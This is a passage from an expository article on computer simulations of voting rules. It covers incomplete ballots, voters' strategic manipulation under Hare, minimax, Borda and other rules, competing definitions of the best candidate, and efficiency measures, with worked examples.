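This can change the result of the nine-voter election from the first section. Four voters ranked A > B > C, three C > B > A and two B > C > A. B was the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, and C won under Hare. Now suppose the four A supporters name only A, although their opinions of the candidates haven't changed. Hare still elects C, because it never used their second choices. But B loses four votes against C, so C wins that contest 3 to 2 and becomes the Condorcet winner. Untreated Borda elects A, with 17 points to C's 13 and B's 12, while the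 modified and averaged versions elect C.

Missing names also mean that minimax needs a more exact definition, because the size of a defeat can be measured by its margin or by the number of votes against the loser. A defeat by 51 to 49 has a smaller margin than one by 40 to 30, but more votes against the loser. The two measures always put defeats in the same order when ballots are complete, but Darlington notes that they can lead minimax to elect different candidates when ballots are incomplete.

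*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested shortened ballots on a larger scale. The researchers used an American survey to place 100,001 voters per state along a line of length 1, and picked three or four of the voters as candidates. In one version, voters ranked only the candidates within a fixed distance of themselves, 0.37 with three candidates and 0.26 with four. In another, ballots were shortened at random. The researchers chose the settings so that about a third of voters named only one candidate, as in real American elections.

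They measured how far each rule's winner was from the median voter. With four candidates and electorates split into two clusters, the average distance with complete ballots was 0.142 for Hare and 0.101 for minimax, so Hare's winner was 40.6% further away. With the distance cut-off, the figures were 0.148 and 0.144, only 2.8% apart. Hare hardly changed, but minimax lost most of its advantage because voters on each side often left out a central candidate who would have been their second choice, as the A supporters left out B.

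Which voters shorten their ballots also matters. In simulated three-candidate elections in Michigan, again with two clusters, minimax's average distance rose from 0.158 to 0.167 with the distance cut-off, but to 0.184 with random shortening. With four candidates in Michigan, the distance cut-off eliminated the gap between the rules, while random shortening only narrowed it.

Rules with similar average distances can still elect different people. In one set of Michigan elections that combined the distance cut-off with low turnout and errors about where candidates stood, Hare and minimax had similar averages but chose different winners about 35% of the time.

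McCune and colleagues also tested Borda, giving no points to candidates a voter left unranked, and Bucklin, which adds second choices to first choices, then third choices, and so on until some candidate appears on a majority of ballots. With the same combination of voter behaviours, four candidates and two clusters, Bucklin had the lowest average distance in 29 states, Borda in 21 and Hare in Vermont, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Minimax did not have the lowest average distance in any state.

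These results are good evidence that complete rankings can exaggerate the advantage of pairwise rules, but weaker evidence of how large that advantage really is, because nobody knows why people stop ranking. McCune and colleagues point out that a voter far to the left might rank every candidate in order to put the one furthest to the right last. Under a distance cut-off, that voter would rank only one candidate. People might also fill in their ballots differently under another rule.

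A study of real ballots found a much smaller effect, although on a different question. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) filled in the short ballots from Scottish council elections by copying how voters with the same first choices had continued. It then checked how often every possible set of winners would give large groups of like-minded voters their share of the seats. This was true in 27.5% of elections with the original ballots and 21.8% with the completed ones. The result is weak evidence about whether a central candidate would win a single-seat election. The method also assumes that people who stopped early would have continued like those who didn't, so it can't reproduce a group of voters who stopped because they disliked everyone else.

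## Adding voters who vote strategically

Voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their views. A simulation can measure how often a group of voters could gain this way, which depends only on the rule and the voters' opinions. It can also include voters who do misreport and measure how good the winner is. This second measurement requires assumptions about what voters know and how they use it, and these assumptions differ widely between published studies.

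### How often strategy could succeed

Green-Armytage and colleagues define *resistance to strategy* as the share of elections in which no group of voters could get a winner they all prefer by changing their ballots. The program first finds the winner when everyone votes sincerely. Then, for each losing candidate, it checks whether the voters who prefer that candidate to the winner could make the candidate win by changing their ballots while everyone else's stay the same. The election counts as resistant if no losing candidate can win this way.

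A small election modelled on one of Green-Armytage and colleagues' examples shows how the rules can differ:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49 | A > B > C |
| 48 | B > A > C |
| 3 | C > B > A |

Under plurality, A wins with 49 votes. C's supporters prefer B to A, and if two of them vote for B, B wins 50 to 49. Under Borda, B wins with 148 points to A's 146. If three of A's supporters rank B last instead of second, B falls to 145 points and A wins.

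Under Hare, C is eliminated first and B beats A 51 to 49. No group of voters can get a result it prefers by voting strategically. B has more than a third of the first choices among all three candidates, and more than half in a contest with either rival. If a group tries to elect A, anyone who ranks B first among the remaining candidates prefers B to A, so they stay out of the group and don't change their ballot. B therefore has an above-average share in every round with A still in the race, so Hare never eliminates B before A. The same argument rules out C. Durand (2025) generalizes this argument in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*.

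*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) calls the strategy in the plurality example compromising and the one in the Borda example burying. *Compromising* means raising a candidate on the ballot to help that candidate win, as C's supporters do when they vote for B. *Burying* means lowering a candidate to stop them winning, as A's supporters do when they rank B last. Plurality, the runoff and Hare are immune to burying because they never use a voter's lower choices while a higher one is still in the race. Green-Armytage found that plurality gave voters an incentive to compromise more often than any of the other seven rules tested, which helps explain why it tends to produce two dominant parties. Borda, Coombs, approval and range were more vulnerable to strategic voting overall.

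Trying every possible set of ballots is impractical. Even in the small election above, A's 49 supporters could divide themselves among the six rankings in more than three million ways. Researchers therefore write a separate test for each rule. For plurality, the group does best if everyone in it votes for the same candidate, so one count is enough. Green-Armytage, in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, saved time by requiring everyone in the group to cast the same ballot. This misses some opportunities, so the results are lower limits. They come from 10,000 elections per setting, with 99 voters and normally distributed positions:

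| Rule | One dimension, 3 candidates | Two dimensions, 3 candidates | Two dimensions, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet-Hare (four versions) | 14.0% | 3.8% | 26.2–27.9% |
| Hare | 14.0% | 4.5% | 28.7% |
| Minimax | 15.2% | 19.1% | 59.9% |
| Plurality | 28.2% | 22.9% | 82.5% |
| Borda | 39.5% | 42.4% | 96.4% |
| Approval | 54.9% | 50.0% | 90.3% |
| Range | 59.4% | 50.0% | 96.1% |

Each figure is the share of elections in which manipulation was possible. Hare's share is much lower than minimax's in two dimensions, but only slightly lower in one dimension with three candidates.

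Durand's *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) explains much of this order with a simple model. Each voter adopts a common favoured ranking with probability *θ* and otherwise picks a ranking at random. In a large electorate with four candidates, a coalition can almost always manipulate plurality if *θ* is below 20%, and almost never if it is above. At 20%, the leading candidate has 40% of first choices, from the 20% of voters who adopt the favoured ranking and a quarter of the rest. Half of the rest, also 40% of all voters, prefer the runner-up to the leader. If *θ* is any lower, these voters outnumber the leader's first choices. The threshold for the runoff is about 6%, and Hare resists manipulation at any *θ* above zero.

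Durand also tested the rules on rankings derived from Netflix ratings. Hare was open to manipulation in fewer than 12% of cases for every number of candidates from three to eleven. With five or more candidates, the manipulation rates of Minimax, Schulze and two similar rules were within half a percentage point of one another, so testing them separately adds little to a study of manipulation.

None of these figures distinguishes easy manipulations from difficult ones. In the small election, burying also works under minimax. If A's supporters all rank B last, C beats B 52 to 48, while B still beats A 51 to 49 and A beats C 97 to 3. A's defeat is the smallest, so A wins. But this takes all 49 of A's supporters, whereas three are enough under Borda. Green-Armytage and colleagues mention measures that would account for the number of voters required, the risk of backfiring, or how easily other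 voters could block the strategy. They chose the yes-or-no measure because it is simple and needs no further assumptions.

### Exaggerating between two front-runners

Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for range voting, ran simulations in which the voters were honest or strategic. The simulations covered 720 combinations of settings. *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, an article by Shentrup on the campaign's website, gives results for two of these, both with five candidates. One had 20 voters with random ratings, and its results were averaged over four million elections. The other had 50 voters and two issues, and its results were averaged over 2.2 million. The scores are social utility efficiencies, in per cent, whereas Smith normally reports *Bayesian regret*, the average amount by which the winner falls short of the best candidate.

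| Rule | Random ratings, honest | Random ratings, strategic | Two issues, honest | Two issues, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 96.7 | 79.0 | 94.7 | 77.0 |
| Approval | 86.3 | 79.0 | 83.5 | 77.0 |
| Borda | 91.3 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 51.8 |
| A Condorcet-consistent rule | 85.2 | 42.6 | 85.4 | 41.3 |
| Hare | 78.5 | 39.1 | 76.3 | 39.2 |
| Plurality | 67.6 | 39.1 | 62.3 | 39.2 |

Strategic range voters give every candidate either the highest or lowest score, so range voting becomes approval voting. Even then, it scored slightly higher than Hare did with honest voters.

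The strategic scores depend heavily on which candidates voters regard as front-runners. If everyone puts their preferred front-runner first, Hare and plurality both become a majority vote between those two, which would explain their identical scores. If the program picks the two front-runners at random from five candidates with independent uniform ratings, the better of the two captures, on average, 48.5% of the gain available from the best of all five. A majority vote captures 81.65% of that, or 39.6% in all, which is almost the score in the table. This suggests that the voters were choosing between two arbitrary candidates, whereas real front-runners usually have some support. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how Hare and plurality would perform with strategic voters when polls are informative.

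Laslier didn't simulate strategic plurality voting because the result would depend mainly on the expectations the researcher gives the voters. If voters expect a contest between two candidates, they vote for one of those two, even when a third would beat either of them one-on-one. Any candidate who can beat at least one rival one-on-one can therefore win if voters have the right expectations.

Real electorates probably contain both sincere and strategic voters. *The 3-candidate left-middle-right scenario* (Smith, 2006) tested a mixture in 623,700 elections with 23 voters and a left, a middle and a right candidate. Half of the voting weight came from "near-honest" range ballots and half from ballots with only top and bottom scores. The mixture did better than either type of ballot alone. It elected the candidate with the highest total in 95.5% of elections, compared with 76.0% for sincere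 plurality.

This doesn't show that strategic voting improves on honesty. Completely honest range ballots would have scored 100% in this model, so Smith made the centrist voters exaggerate their ratings of the nearer extreme even on the near-honest ballots. The other ballots differ mainly in that left-wing and right-wing voters exaggerate too, which may partly offset the centrists' exaggerations. Smith acknowledges that the result may be peculiar to the model, and that the model can't really represent strategic voters because it has no polls.

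### Voters who respond to polls

In his 2017 simulations, Jameson Quinn called social utility efficiency *voter satisfaction efficiency*. *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023) is the published successor to those simulations. In *STAR* voting, voters score candidates from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff, in which each ballot counts for the finalist the voter scored higher. Quinn's early simulations helped settle the choice of scale, because 0 to 5 did better than coarser scales and finer ones added little.

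Sara Wolk directs the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR. According to the coalition's *Election Accuracy*, Quinn was vice chair of another reform group, the Center for Election Science, in 2017 and joined the coalition's board in 2020. Wolk and colleagues say Quinn originally hoped to find support for a different family of rules, which includes majority judgment.

Their main tests used 10,000 electorates with six candidates and either 101 or 5,001 voters, grouped into clusters on issues of unequal importance. The program first runs an approval poll, adds random error with a standard deviation of 5% of the electorate, and uses the result to estimate each candidate's chance of winning. A voter's expected rating of the winner is the sum of each rating times that candidate's chance. Under plurality, a strategic voter chooses the candidate with the highest value of

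chance of winning × (rating − expected rating of the winner).

Suppose a voter's expected rating of the winner is 4.5:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Chance of winning | 10% | 45% | 40% | 5% |
| Chance × (rating − 4.5) | 0.55 | 0.675 | −1.00 | −0.225 |

Under plurality, this voter compromises on B. Under approval, the voter approves A and B, the candidates above 4.5. *Smith/minimax* applies minimax to the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside it. It is named after a different Smith. Under this rule, the voter ranks candidates by the last row and votes B > A > D > C, compromising on B and burying C. Under Hare, the voter ranks the candidates with negative values honestly, and so votes B > A > C > D.

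Smith/minimax and STAR had the highest efficiency of the rules tested. Responding to polls benefited the strategic voters under every rule except Smith/minimax and Hare, where honest voting served voters better. It also raised efficiency under every rule where it benefited them. Wolk and colleagues report broadly similar results with other numbers of candidates, simpler spatial models and impartial culture.

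They also measured the incentive to use particular strategies. The program converts the voters in a faction to a strategy one at a time, starting with whoever has most to gain, until the winner changes. It records how much the last voter converted gained or lost, as a share of the gap between that voter's favourite and an average candidate, and averages this over all elections. Ranking a front-runner above one's favourite produced an average gain of 14% under plurality and 3% under Hare. Setting the approval cutoff between the two front-runners gained 10% under approval, and exaggerating scores without changing their order gained 2% under STAR. Under Smith/minimax, every strategy tested produced an average loss.

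### When strategy raises total ratings

Mukherjee simulates only honest voters and describes the results as a best case for each rule. Other simulations contradict this for plurality. Laslier summarises 2008 work by Aki Lehtinen, who simulated three-candidate elections in which voters' beliefs about the race were the sincere vote shares with noise added. Approval did well, while plurality often failed to elect the candidate with the highest total rating, though it failed less often when voters were strategic.

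A strategic ballot can carry information that a sincere one leaves out. In this electorate, every voter expects A and B each to have a 45% chance of winning and C a 10% chance:

| Number of voters | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C | Sincere vote | Strategic vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10 | 5 | 0 | A | A |
| 38 | 5 | 10 | 0 | B | B |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 | C | B |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | C | C |
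| Total rating | 630 | 680 | 200 | | |

With sincere votes, A wins with 42. Under the formula of Wolk and colleagues, the ten C supporters who like B almost as much as C switch to B, while the ten who dislike both A and B stay with C. B then wins 48 to 42. B also has the highest total rating, although A would win a straight contest between the two by 52 to 48. Strategic voting therefore gives a better result than majority rule here, because only the voters who care strongly about the choice between A and B change their ballots.

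*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) also found, in a separate simulation, that strategic voting raised the average satisfaction of both strategic and "lazy" voters. The strategic voters gained little advantage over the lazy ones.

Strategic voting can affect Borda very differently. In Laslier's simulations, all voters see the same announced ranking of the candidates. Each voter ranks their preferred candidate of the top two first and the other last. Going down the rest of the list, the voter gives each candidate they prefer to the announced leader the highest free place, and each other candidate the lowest. The candidate at the bottom of the list gets the one remaining place, which is often second.

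Strategic voting under the Borda count can elect the worst candidate. Suppose the true order of merit is 1, 2, 3, 4, and a fraction *ε* of voters mistakenly think 2 is better than 1. The mistaken voters vote 2 > 4 > 3 > 1, and the others vote 1 > 4 > 3 > 2. Candidate 1 averages 3(1 − *ε*) points and candidate 4 averages 2, so candidate 4 overtakes candidate 1 once more than a third of voters are mistaken. With *m* candidates, the threshold is 1/(*m* − 1), so with 15 candidates and 11 voters, one mistaken voter is enough. With three candidates, the worst candidate cannot win this way, so the effect does not appear in three-candidate studies.

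Laslier simulated elections with 15 candidates and 11 voters, who were trying to identify the truly best candidate but sometimes made mistakes. When they voted sincerely under the Borda rule, the winner's average true rank was 1.10. When they all responded strategically to that result, the average became 14.41, almost the worst possible. As they kept responding to each new result, it went to 4.90, 1.54, 5.35 and then 2.32.

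Approval voting was much steadier. Its voters approve everyone they prefer to the announced leader, and also approve the leader if they prefer the leader to the runner-up. Over five rounds, the winner's average rank stayed between 1.24 and 1.47, better than the 2.35 for sincere Copeland voting, which supplied the first announcement. If the announced leader is the Condorcet winner, more than half the voters approve the leader and fewer than half approve any rival, so the leader wins again. Copeland always ranks a Condorcet winner first, so starting from its ranking favoured approval voting whenever there was one.

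Laslier calls it extreme to assume that everyone responds at once to the same announcement, and expects sincere voters to soften the effect. Estimates of the share of strategic voters vary widely. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) cites about 35% for British voters and 63–85% for Japanese voters. It also notes that there is almost no such research on Hare, approval or STAR outside the laboratory. Researchers can't safely assume that voters' habits under one rule carry over to another, so it makes sense to vary the share of strategic voters and what they know.

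### Burying under minimax

Darlington argues that burying is too risky under minimax for most voters to try it. Take the case in which B beats A and A beats C, and A's supporters rank B below C so that C beats B. This creates a cycle in which each candidate has one defeat, and minimax elects the candidate with the smallest. The outcome therefore depends on which of the three margins is smallest:

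| Smallest margin | Winner | Result for A's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | A | The plan works |
| A over C | C | Their least-liked candidate wins |
| C over B | B | Nothing changes |

The plan can work only if A beats C by more than B beats A, and the plotters can't alter either margin. In the small election at the start of this section, A beat C by 94 votes and B beat A by only 2, so burying was safe. It backfires in this one:

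| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A > B > C |
| 12 | B > A > C |
| 20 | B > C > A |
| 28 | C > B > A |

If everyone votes sincerely, B wins, beating A by 20 votes and C by 44. If all 40 of A's supporters rank B last, C beats B by 36. C then wins because its loss to A, by 4 votes, is the smallest defeat. Changing the number of strategic voters doesn't help A's supporters, since B still wins with 23 of them and C wins with 25 or more. If C had been ahead of A, the strategy could have made C the Condorcet winner.

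A plot is riskier when the other side plots too. Suppose that in the small election, A's supporters rank B last and B's supporters rank A last. C then beats A 51 to 49 and B 52 to 48, becoming the Condorcet winner with only three first choices. Darlington also argues that a plot in a large public election needs too many people to stay secret. News of it could put off some of A's sincere supporters and lead more of B's to vote.

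Burying under Borda requires much less organisation. In Darlington's example, A leads B 55% to 45%, and four minor candidates are also standing. A voter who moves A from second place to last takes four points from A. If 2.7% of the electorate does this, A loses 10.8 points for every 100 voters, enough to overturn the ten-point lead. These voters risk little if everyone else ranks the minor candidates below both A and B.

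On average, burying lost more than it gained under Smith/minimax in the simulations by Wolk and colleagues, which supports Darlington. But their program applied the strategy in every election, even when the margins made it a bad idea. A party with good polls could choose to bury a rival only when the margins were favourable. In Darlington's own simulation, a large enough group of plotters could succeed in a "very noticeable fraction of all trials".

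Durand points out that an opportunity for strategic voting can do harm even if nobody uses it, because sincere voters who discover it after the count may regret their ballots and trust the result less. Darlington's objection that voters can't know the margins beforehand doesn't answer this, because anyone can calculate them once the full rankings are published. In the small election, A's 49 supporters would learn that they could have got a result they preferred by voting insincerely.

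Green-Armytage and colleagues give further reasons to care about possible manipulation. If voters habitually compromise, a better candidate from a third party may never get a chance, and politicians face less competition. The public also learns less about what voters want from insincere ballots. The more often voters can gain by voting insincerely under a rule, the harder it is to predict its results from simulations with sincere voters. The researchers expect more frequent opportunities for manipulation to lead to more actual manipulation, other things being equal.

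The risk of strategic voting and the number of voters it requires differ greatly between Borda and minimax, so a simple count of manipulable elections probably understates minimax's practical advantage.

Hare is immune to burying. Darlington says that Condorcet-Hare is immune to this plot too, but the plot can work if A would win under Hare. Suppose 40 voters rank A > B > C, 25 rank B > A > C and 35 rank C > B > A. B is the Condorcet winner. If A's supporters rank B last, they create a cycle. Hare then eliminates B, who has the fewest first choices, and A beats C 65 to 35. In the two earlier elections the plot fails under Condorcet-Hare because B is also the Hare winner. Darlington still prefers minimax, mainly because it chose better winners than Condorcet-Hare when voters were sincere. Darlington proposes trying minimax in real elections and giving it up if successful plots become common.

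## Deciding which candidate counts as the best

After the program counts the ballots under every rule, it still needs a candidate to compare the winners with. In the nine-voter election of the first section, A, B and C were each the best by a different standard, so the choice of standard determines which rules count as having picked the best candidate. Darlington used six definitions of the best candidate in eleven studies, one at a time, and each definition reflects a view of what elections are for.

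### Shared goals and conflicting goals

Voters may all want the same thing and disagree only about who would deliver it. Darlington's example is a nonprofit organisation whose members agree on its goals and are electing a president. The best candidate is then the one with the highest true quality, and a vote for anyone else is a mistake. Adding up the voters' ratings makes sense for the same reason that averaging several measurements of a table does. If the voters' errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large, the candidate with the highest average rating is most likely to be the best.

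In public elections, voters usually want different things on taxes, military spending or regulation. Darlington sees the purpose of such an election as finding a compromise between competing goals. No candidate is best for everybody, so the researcher has to decide how to weigh one voter's wishes against another's.

Darlington also describes a way to tell the two cases apart. If voters share their goals and make independent errors, knowing that someone prefers A to B doesn't help predict whether they prefer C to D. If A and C are both to the left of B and D, it does help. With only three candidates, the test correlates the preference for B over A with the preference for B over C. Under shared goals, a voter who overrates B tends to prefer B to both, so the correlation is positive. If B stands between A and C on the issues, few voters like B least, and the correlation is negative. Darlington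 tried this on 1,000 artificial voters and 50 candidates in two dimensions. Of about 58,800 such correlations, 4,075 were below −0.1, and the lowest was −0.754.

The test depends on the errors being independent. If half the members read a newsletter that praises A and C, their choices will be correlated even though everyone has the same goals. A clear correlation therefore rules out independent mistakes about quality, but it doesn't prove that voters want different things.

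### Majority, total or centre

In *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, Grofman defines the Condorcet winner by the voters' true preferences. A simulation with strategic or incomplete ballots therefore has to identify that candidate from the original ratings. This definition suits someone who thinks a majority should get its way in any choice between two candidates, but no candidate meets it when the majority preferences form a cycle.

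One candidate always has the highest total rating, unless there is a tie. Green-Armytage and colleagues call having the highest total "a plausible operational definition" of the best candidate. This definition suits someone who wants the result to do the most good overall and thinks a strong preference should count for more than a weak one.

A third definition picks the candidate nearest the centre of the voters, but studies define the centre differently. Darlington wants a chief executive who fairly represents everyone, and measures each candidate's distance from the voters' average position. McCune and colleagues use the median voter, and one of Mukherjee's studies uses the point with the smallest total distance to all voters. Suppose five voters stand on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, with candidate A at 2 and candidate B at 5. The median is 2 and the mean is 4, so A is nearer the median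 and B is nearer the mean.

| | A | B | Better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who are nearer | 4 | 1 | A |
| Distance from the median voter | 0 | 3 | A |
| Distance from the mean | 2 | 1 | B |
| Total distance to all voters | 16 | 23 | A |
| Total squared distance to all voters | 150 | 135 | B |
| Distance to the furthest voter | 12 | 9 | B |

B is nearest the mean and also has the smallest total squared distance from the voters. These two measures always pick the same candidate because, in any electorate of *n* voters, a candidate's total squared distance equals *n* times the candidate's squared distance from the mean, plus a constant that is the same for every candidate. The candidate nearest the mean therefore has the highest total rating, if ratings fall with squared distance. Darlington chose the mean over the median for simplicity and assumed that this made little difference.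 That assumption is reasonable for the normal distributions in those studies, but not for a skewed electorate like this one.

A central candidate may also be one that no voter considers good. In the earlier example of two distant camps and an S-shaped curve, the candidate in the middle had a much lower average rating than the partisan. Distance from the centre is a safer measure of how moderate a winner is than of how good the winner is, and McCune and colleagues use it to measure moderation. They add that their results shouldn't be read as an endorsement of any voting method.

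### Winners hidden by chance

Some definitions treat the votes as an imperfect reading of opinion, and the best candidate as the one whom a better reading would have found. Darlington built several studies on this idea:

- **Error.** The program starts with an electorate that has a Condorcet winner and adds random errors to the ratings until there is a cycle. The best candidate is the original Condorcet winner.
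- **Sampling.** The program creates 200 voters, of whom a random 75 vote. The best candidate is the Condorcet winner among all 200, in elections where the 75 produce a cycle.
- **Asymmetry.** The program draws symmetric positions and then skews them. The best candidate is the one who was the Condorcet winner before the skewing.
- **A changed vote.** The program picks one voter who ranked the Condorcet winner first and moves that candidate to last place on the ballot. If this creates a cycle, the best candidate is the one who was moved.

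Another definition uses voters' preferences after the election. H. P. Young remarked in 1977 that, for society to function smoothly, an office-holder should be preferred to all the other candidates while in office as well as on election day. Darlington turned this into a test for elections with a cycle. After each rule has picked its winner, the program moves the voters by up to five of the small random steps described earlier, and whoever becomes the Condorcet winner counts as the best candidate. About two thirds of the elections still had a cycle after five steps, and Darlington dropped them, so the test covers only cycles that were already very close to disappearing.

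All these studies leave out elections in which the disturbance didn't cause a cycle. In some of these elections, an error makes the wrong candidate the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet-consistent rule elects the wrong candidate. In others, perhaps the majority, the right candidate remains the Condorcet winner, so those rules all succeed where plurality or Hare may fail. Leaving out these elections is harmless when comparing minimax with Schulze, since both elect the Condorcet winner, but it can bias a comparison of either rule with Hare or plurality in either direction.

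### Protecting the worst-off voter

A candidate can have the highest total and still be a disaster for some voters. Armstrong and Mattei use a family of definitions, called *power means*, that give varying amounts of weight to the people who like a candidate least. If *n* voters rate a candidate *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the candidate's score is

((*r*₁^*p* + … + *r*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, so the best candidate is the one with the highest total. As *p* falls, low ratings count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of all the ratings multiplied together, which economists call *Nash* welfare. As *p* goes to minus infinity, only the lowest rating counts. This is the *egalitarian* definition. At the other extreme, only the highest rating counts, which Armstrong and Mattei include for completeness and describe as largely representing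 unfairness. The nine-voter election gives these scores:

| What the score uses | *p* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating only | ∞ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 1 | 4.89 | 4.56 | 4.44 |
| A power mean in between | 0.5 | 2.96 | 4.20 | 2.41 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 3.92 | 0 |
| Lowest rating only | −∞ | 0 | 3 | 0 |

B overtakes A once *p* drops below about 0.85, so even a mild concern for unhappy voters changes which candidate counts as best. A and C each have a geometric mean of zero, because a single rating of 0 is enough to make the mean zero.

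The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 20 points to every rating in this election keeps the totals in the same order, but A replaces B as the candidate with the highest geometric mean. Zero must therefore stand for a real outcome. In bargaining theory, it stands for what a person gets if there is no agreement, and the Nash solution maximises the product of everyone's gains over that point. A contributor to *thoughts on voting methods*, a LessWrong forum discussion, would prefer something like a bargaining solution to the highest total. A researcher who follows this advice has to decide what each voter gets if nobody is elected.

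The definition affects which rule does best. For large electorates of independent voters who treat the candidates alike, Armstrong and Mattei prove that the best ranked rule gives a fixed number of points for each place, whatever finite *p* the researcher chooses. Under the geometric mean, the points for a place should equal the average logarithm of the rating for that place. For three candidates and uniform ratings between 0 and 1, these averages are −1/3, −5/6 and −11/6, which makes second place worth 2/3 of a point if first place is worth 1 and last place 0. Under the ordinary average, second place is worth 1/2, as in Borda. The best rule approaches plurality as *p* rises and anti-plurality as *p* falls, though the latter requires that no rating can come arbitrarily close to zero.

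The egalitarian definition is of little use in a large electorate with independent uniform ratings. Among 10,000 such ratings, the lowest averages 0.0001, so every candidate has a voter who rates them near zero. The definition is more informative for a small committee, or for a program that treats each social group as one voter.

### Four measures

Whatever the definition, the researcher also has to choose between counting successes and measuring losses. The two usual counts are

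Condorcet efficiency = (elections in which the rule elects the Condorcet winner)/(elections that have one)

utilitarian hit rate = (elections in which the rule elects the candidate with the highest total)/(all elections).

Every Condorcet-consistent rule has a Condorcet efficiency of 100% by definition, so this measure can't distinguish minimax from Schulze. Under either definition of "best", counting how often a rule elects the best candidate also ignores how bad its failures are. Suppose one rule elects the best candidate in 90 elections out of 100 and falls 50 points short in the other 10, while another succeeds in only 60 but falls just 5 points short in the other 40. The first rule succeeds more often, but its average loss is 5 points, compared with 2 for the second.

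The other two measures use averages over all the simulated elections. Let *W* be the average total rating of the rule's winner, *B* that of the best candidate, and *R* that of a randomly chosen candidate. Then

regret = *B* − *W*

social utility efficiency = (*W* − *R*)/(*B* − *R*) = 1 − regret/(*B* − *R*).

Regret is measured in rating points, so doubling every rating doubles the regret. Some studies divide it by the number of voters. Efficiency has no units and is negative for a rule that does worse than choosing a candidate at random.

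In the nine-voter election, the best total is 44 and the three candidates average 41.67. A rule that elects B has a regret of 3 points, or a third of a point per voter, and scores

(41 − 41.67)/(44 − 41.67) = −0.29.

B is the Condorcet winner, yet on this measure electing B is worse than drawing a name from a hat. Electing C scores −0.71.

One election is a poor basis for such a ratio, because the denominator can be tiny. Suppose a rule elects the best candidate in an election with totals of 70, 40 and 10, so it scores 100%. In a second election, the totals are 45, 44 and 44, and the rule elects a candidate with 44. It loses only one point, but its score is (44 − 44.33)/(45 − 44.33), or −50%. The average of the two scores is 25%. Averaging the totals across the elections first gives (57 − 42.17)/(57.5 − 42.17), or 97%, which is fairer to a rule that lost only one point in two elections. If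 all the candidates in an election have the same total, the ratio for that election is undefined.

Most published efficiencies therefore follow Weber's definition, which, in the passages that endolith transcribes, takes the expected totals before dividing. This lets elections with a lot at stake dominate the result. Totals grow with the number of voters, so a researcher who pools electorates of different sizes should use average ratings or report each size separately.

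Green-Armytage and colleagues also mention the average ratio of the winner's total to the highest total. This measure doesn't compare the winner with a randomly chosen candidate, so most rules score well on it. Electing B scores 41/44, or 93%, and would score 98% if every rating were 10 points higher. They calculated both this measure and the hit rate and found little difference in the results. They reported the hit rate because it matched the form of their measure of resistance to strategy.

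### Adding ratings across people

Totals, regret and efficiency all assume that a point for one voter is worth the same as a point for another, but voters' choices can't establish this. Suppose a voter rates A at 10 and C at 0, and would be equally happy with B for certain or a gamble with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C. B's rating must then be 3. Doubling all of this voter's ratings would double their influence on the total without changing any of their choices.

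The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding people's ratings anyway. In 1955 he proved that a weighted sum of individual ratings is the only possible standard if each person, and society as a whole, judges gambles by their average value, and if society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is.

A related example supports the argument. Suppose one voter rates A at 10, B at 0 and C at 4, and another rates A at 0, B at 10 and C at 4. By the egalitarian definition, C is better than either A or B, so a society that judges gambles by their average value must prefer C to a coin toss between A and B. But the toss is worth an average of 5 to each voter, so both prefer it to C. An egalitarian can answer that society need not judge gambles by their average value, and may care about who ends up with nothing.

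Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle what the weights should be. To argue for equal weights, Harsanyi asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected. That person would want the highest average, but they would have to compare being one voter with being another, which is the comparison in dispute. In the nine-voter election, the best candidate depends on how that comparison is made. Stretching each voter's ratings to run from 0 to 10 changes only the ratings of the two voters who like B best, but B then has the highest total, with 41 to A's 40 and C's 37.5.

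Majoritarians object to adding up voters' ratings because they think people should have an equal say however strongly they feel. Suppose 51 voters rate A at 6 and B at 5, while 49 rate A at 0 and B at 10. B has the higher total, 745 to 306, although most voters prefer A. Darlington criticizes range voting because it can ignore majority rule completely. A utilitarian would reply that electing A instead of B leaves 51 people one point better off each and 49 people ten points worse off each.

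The majority and utilitarian standards can favor the same candidate. In a two-candidate election, if each candidate's supporters care equally about the result on average, the majority's candidate also has the higher total utility. Someone who knows only how many voters support each candidate, and has no reason to think either group cares more, should therefore expect the majority's candidate to be the best by the utilitarian standard too.

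Green-Armytage and colleagues reply that the ratings in a simulation are known. This deals with the problem of observing them, but it doesn't answer majoritarians, who would object to adding ratings even if they were known. It also leaves the comparison between people to the model that generates the ratings. Drawing everyone's ratings from one distribution assumes that no group of voters cares more than another, and using one distance formula for everybody assumes that a given distance is equally bad for every voter. A researcher can test how much these assumptions matter by multiplying each voter's ratings by a random positive number and running the study again. The rankings and the Condorcet winner stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the comparison between people.

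### When the definitions agree

In many simulated elections the choice of definition makes no difference. A candidate can be the best by several definitions at once if they have a large enough lead in quality or are nearest the centre of a large symmetric electorate. Definitions give different best candidates in small or skewed electorates, in electorates with separate camps, and wherever some voters feel much more strongly than others. In Merrill's simulations, the Borda, Black and Coombs rules did well on both Condorcet efficiency and social utility efficiency, while plurality did badly.

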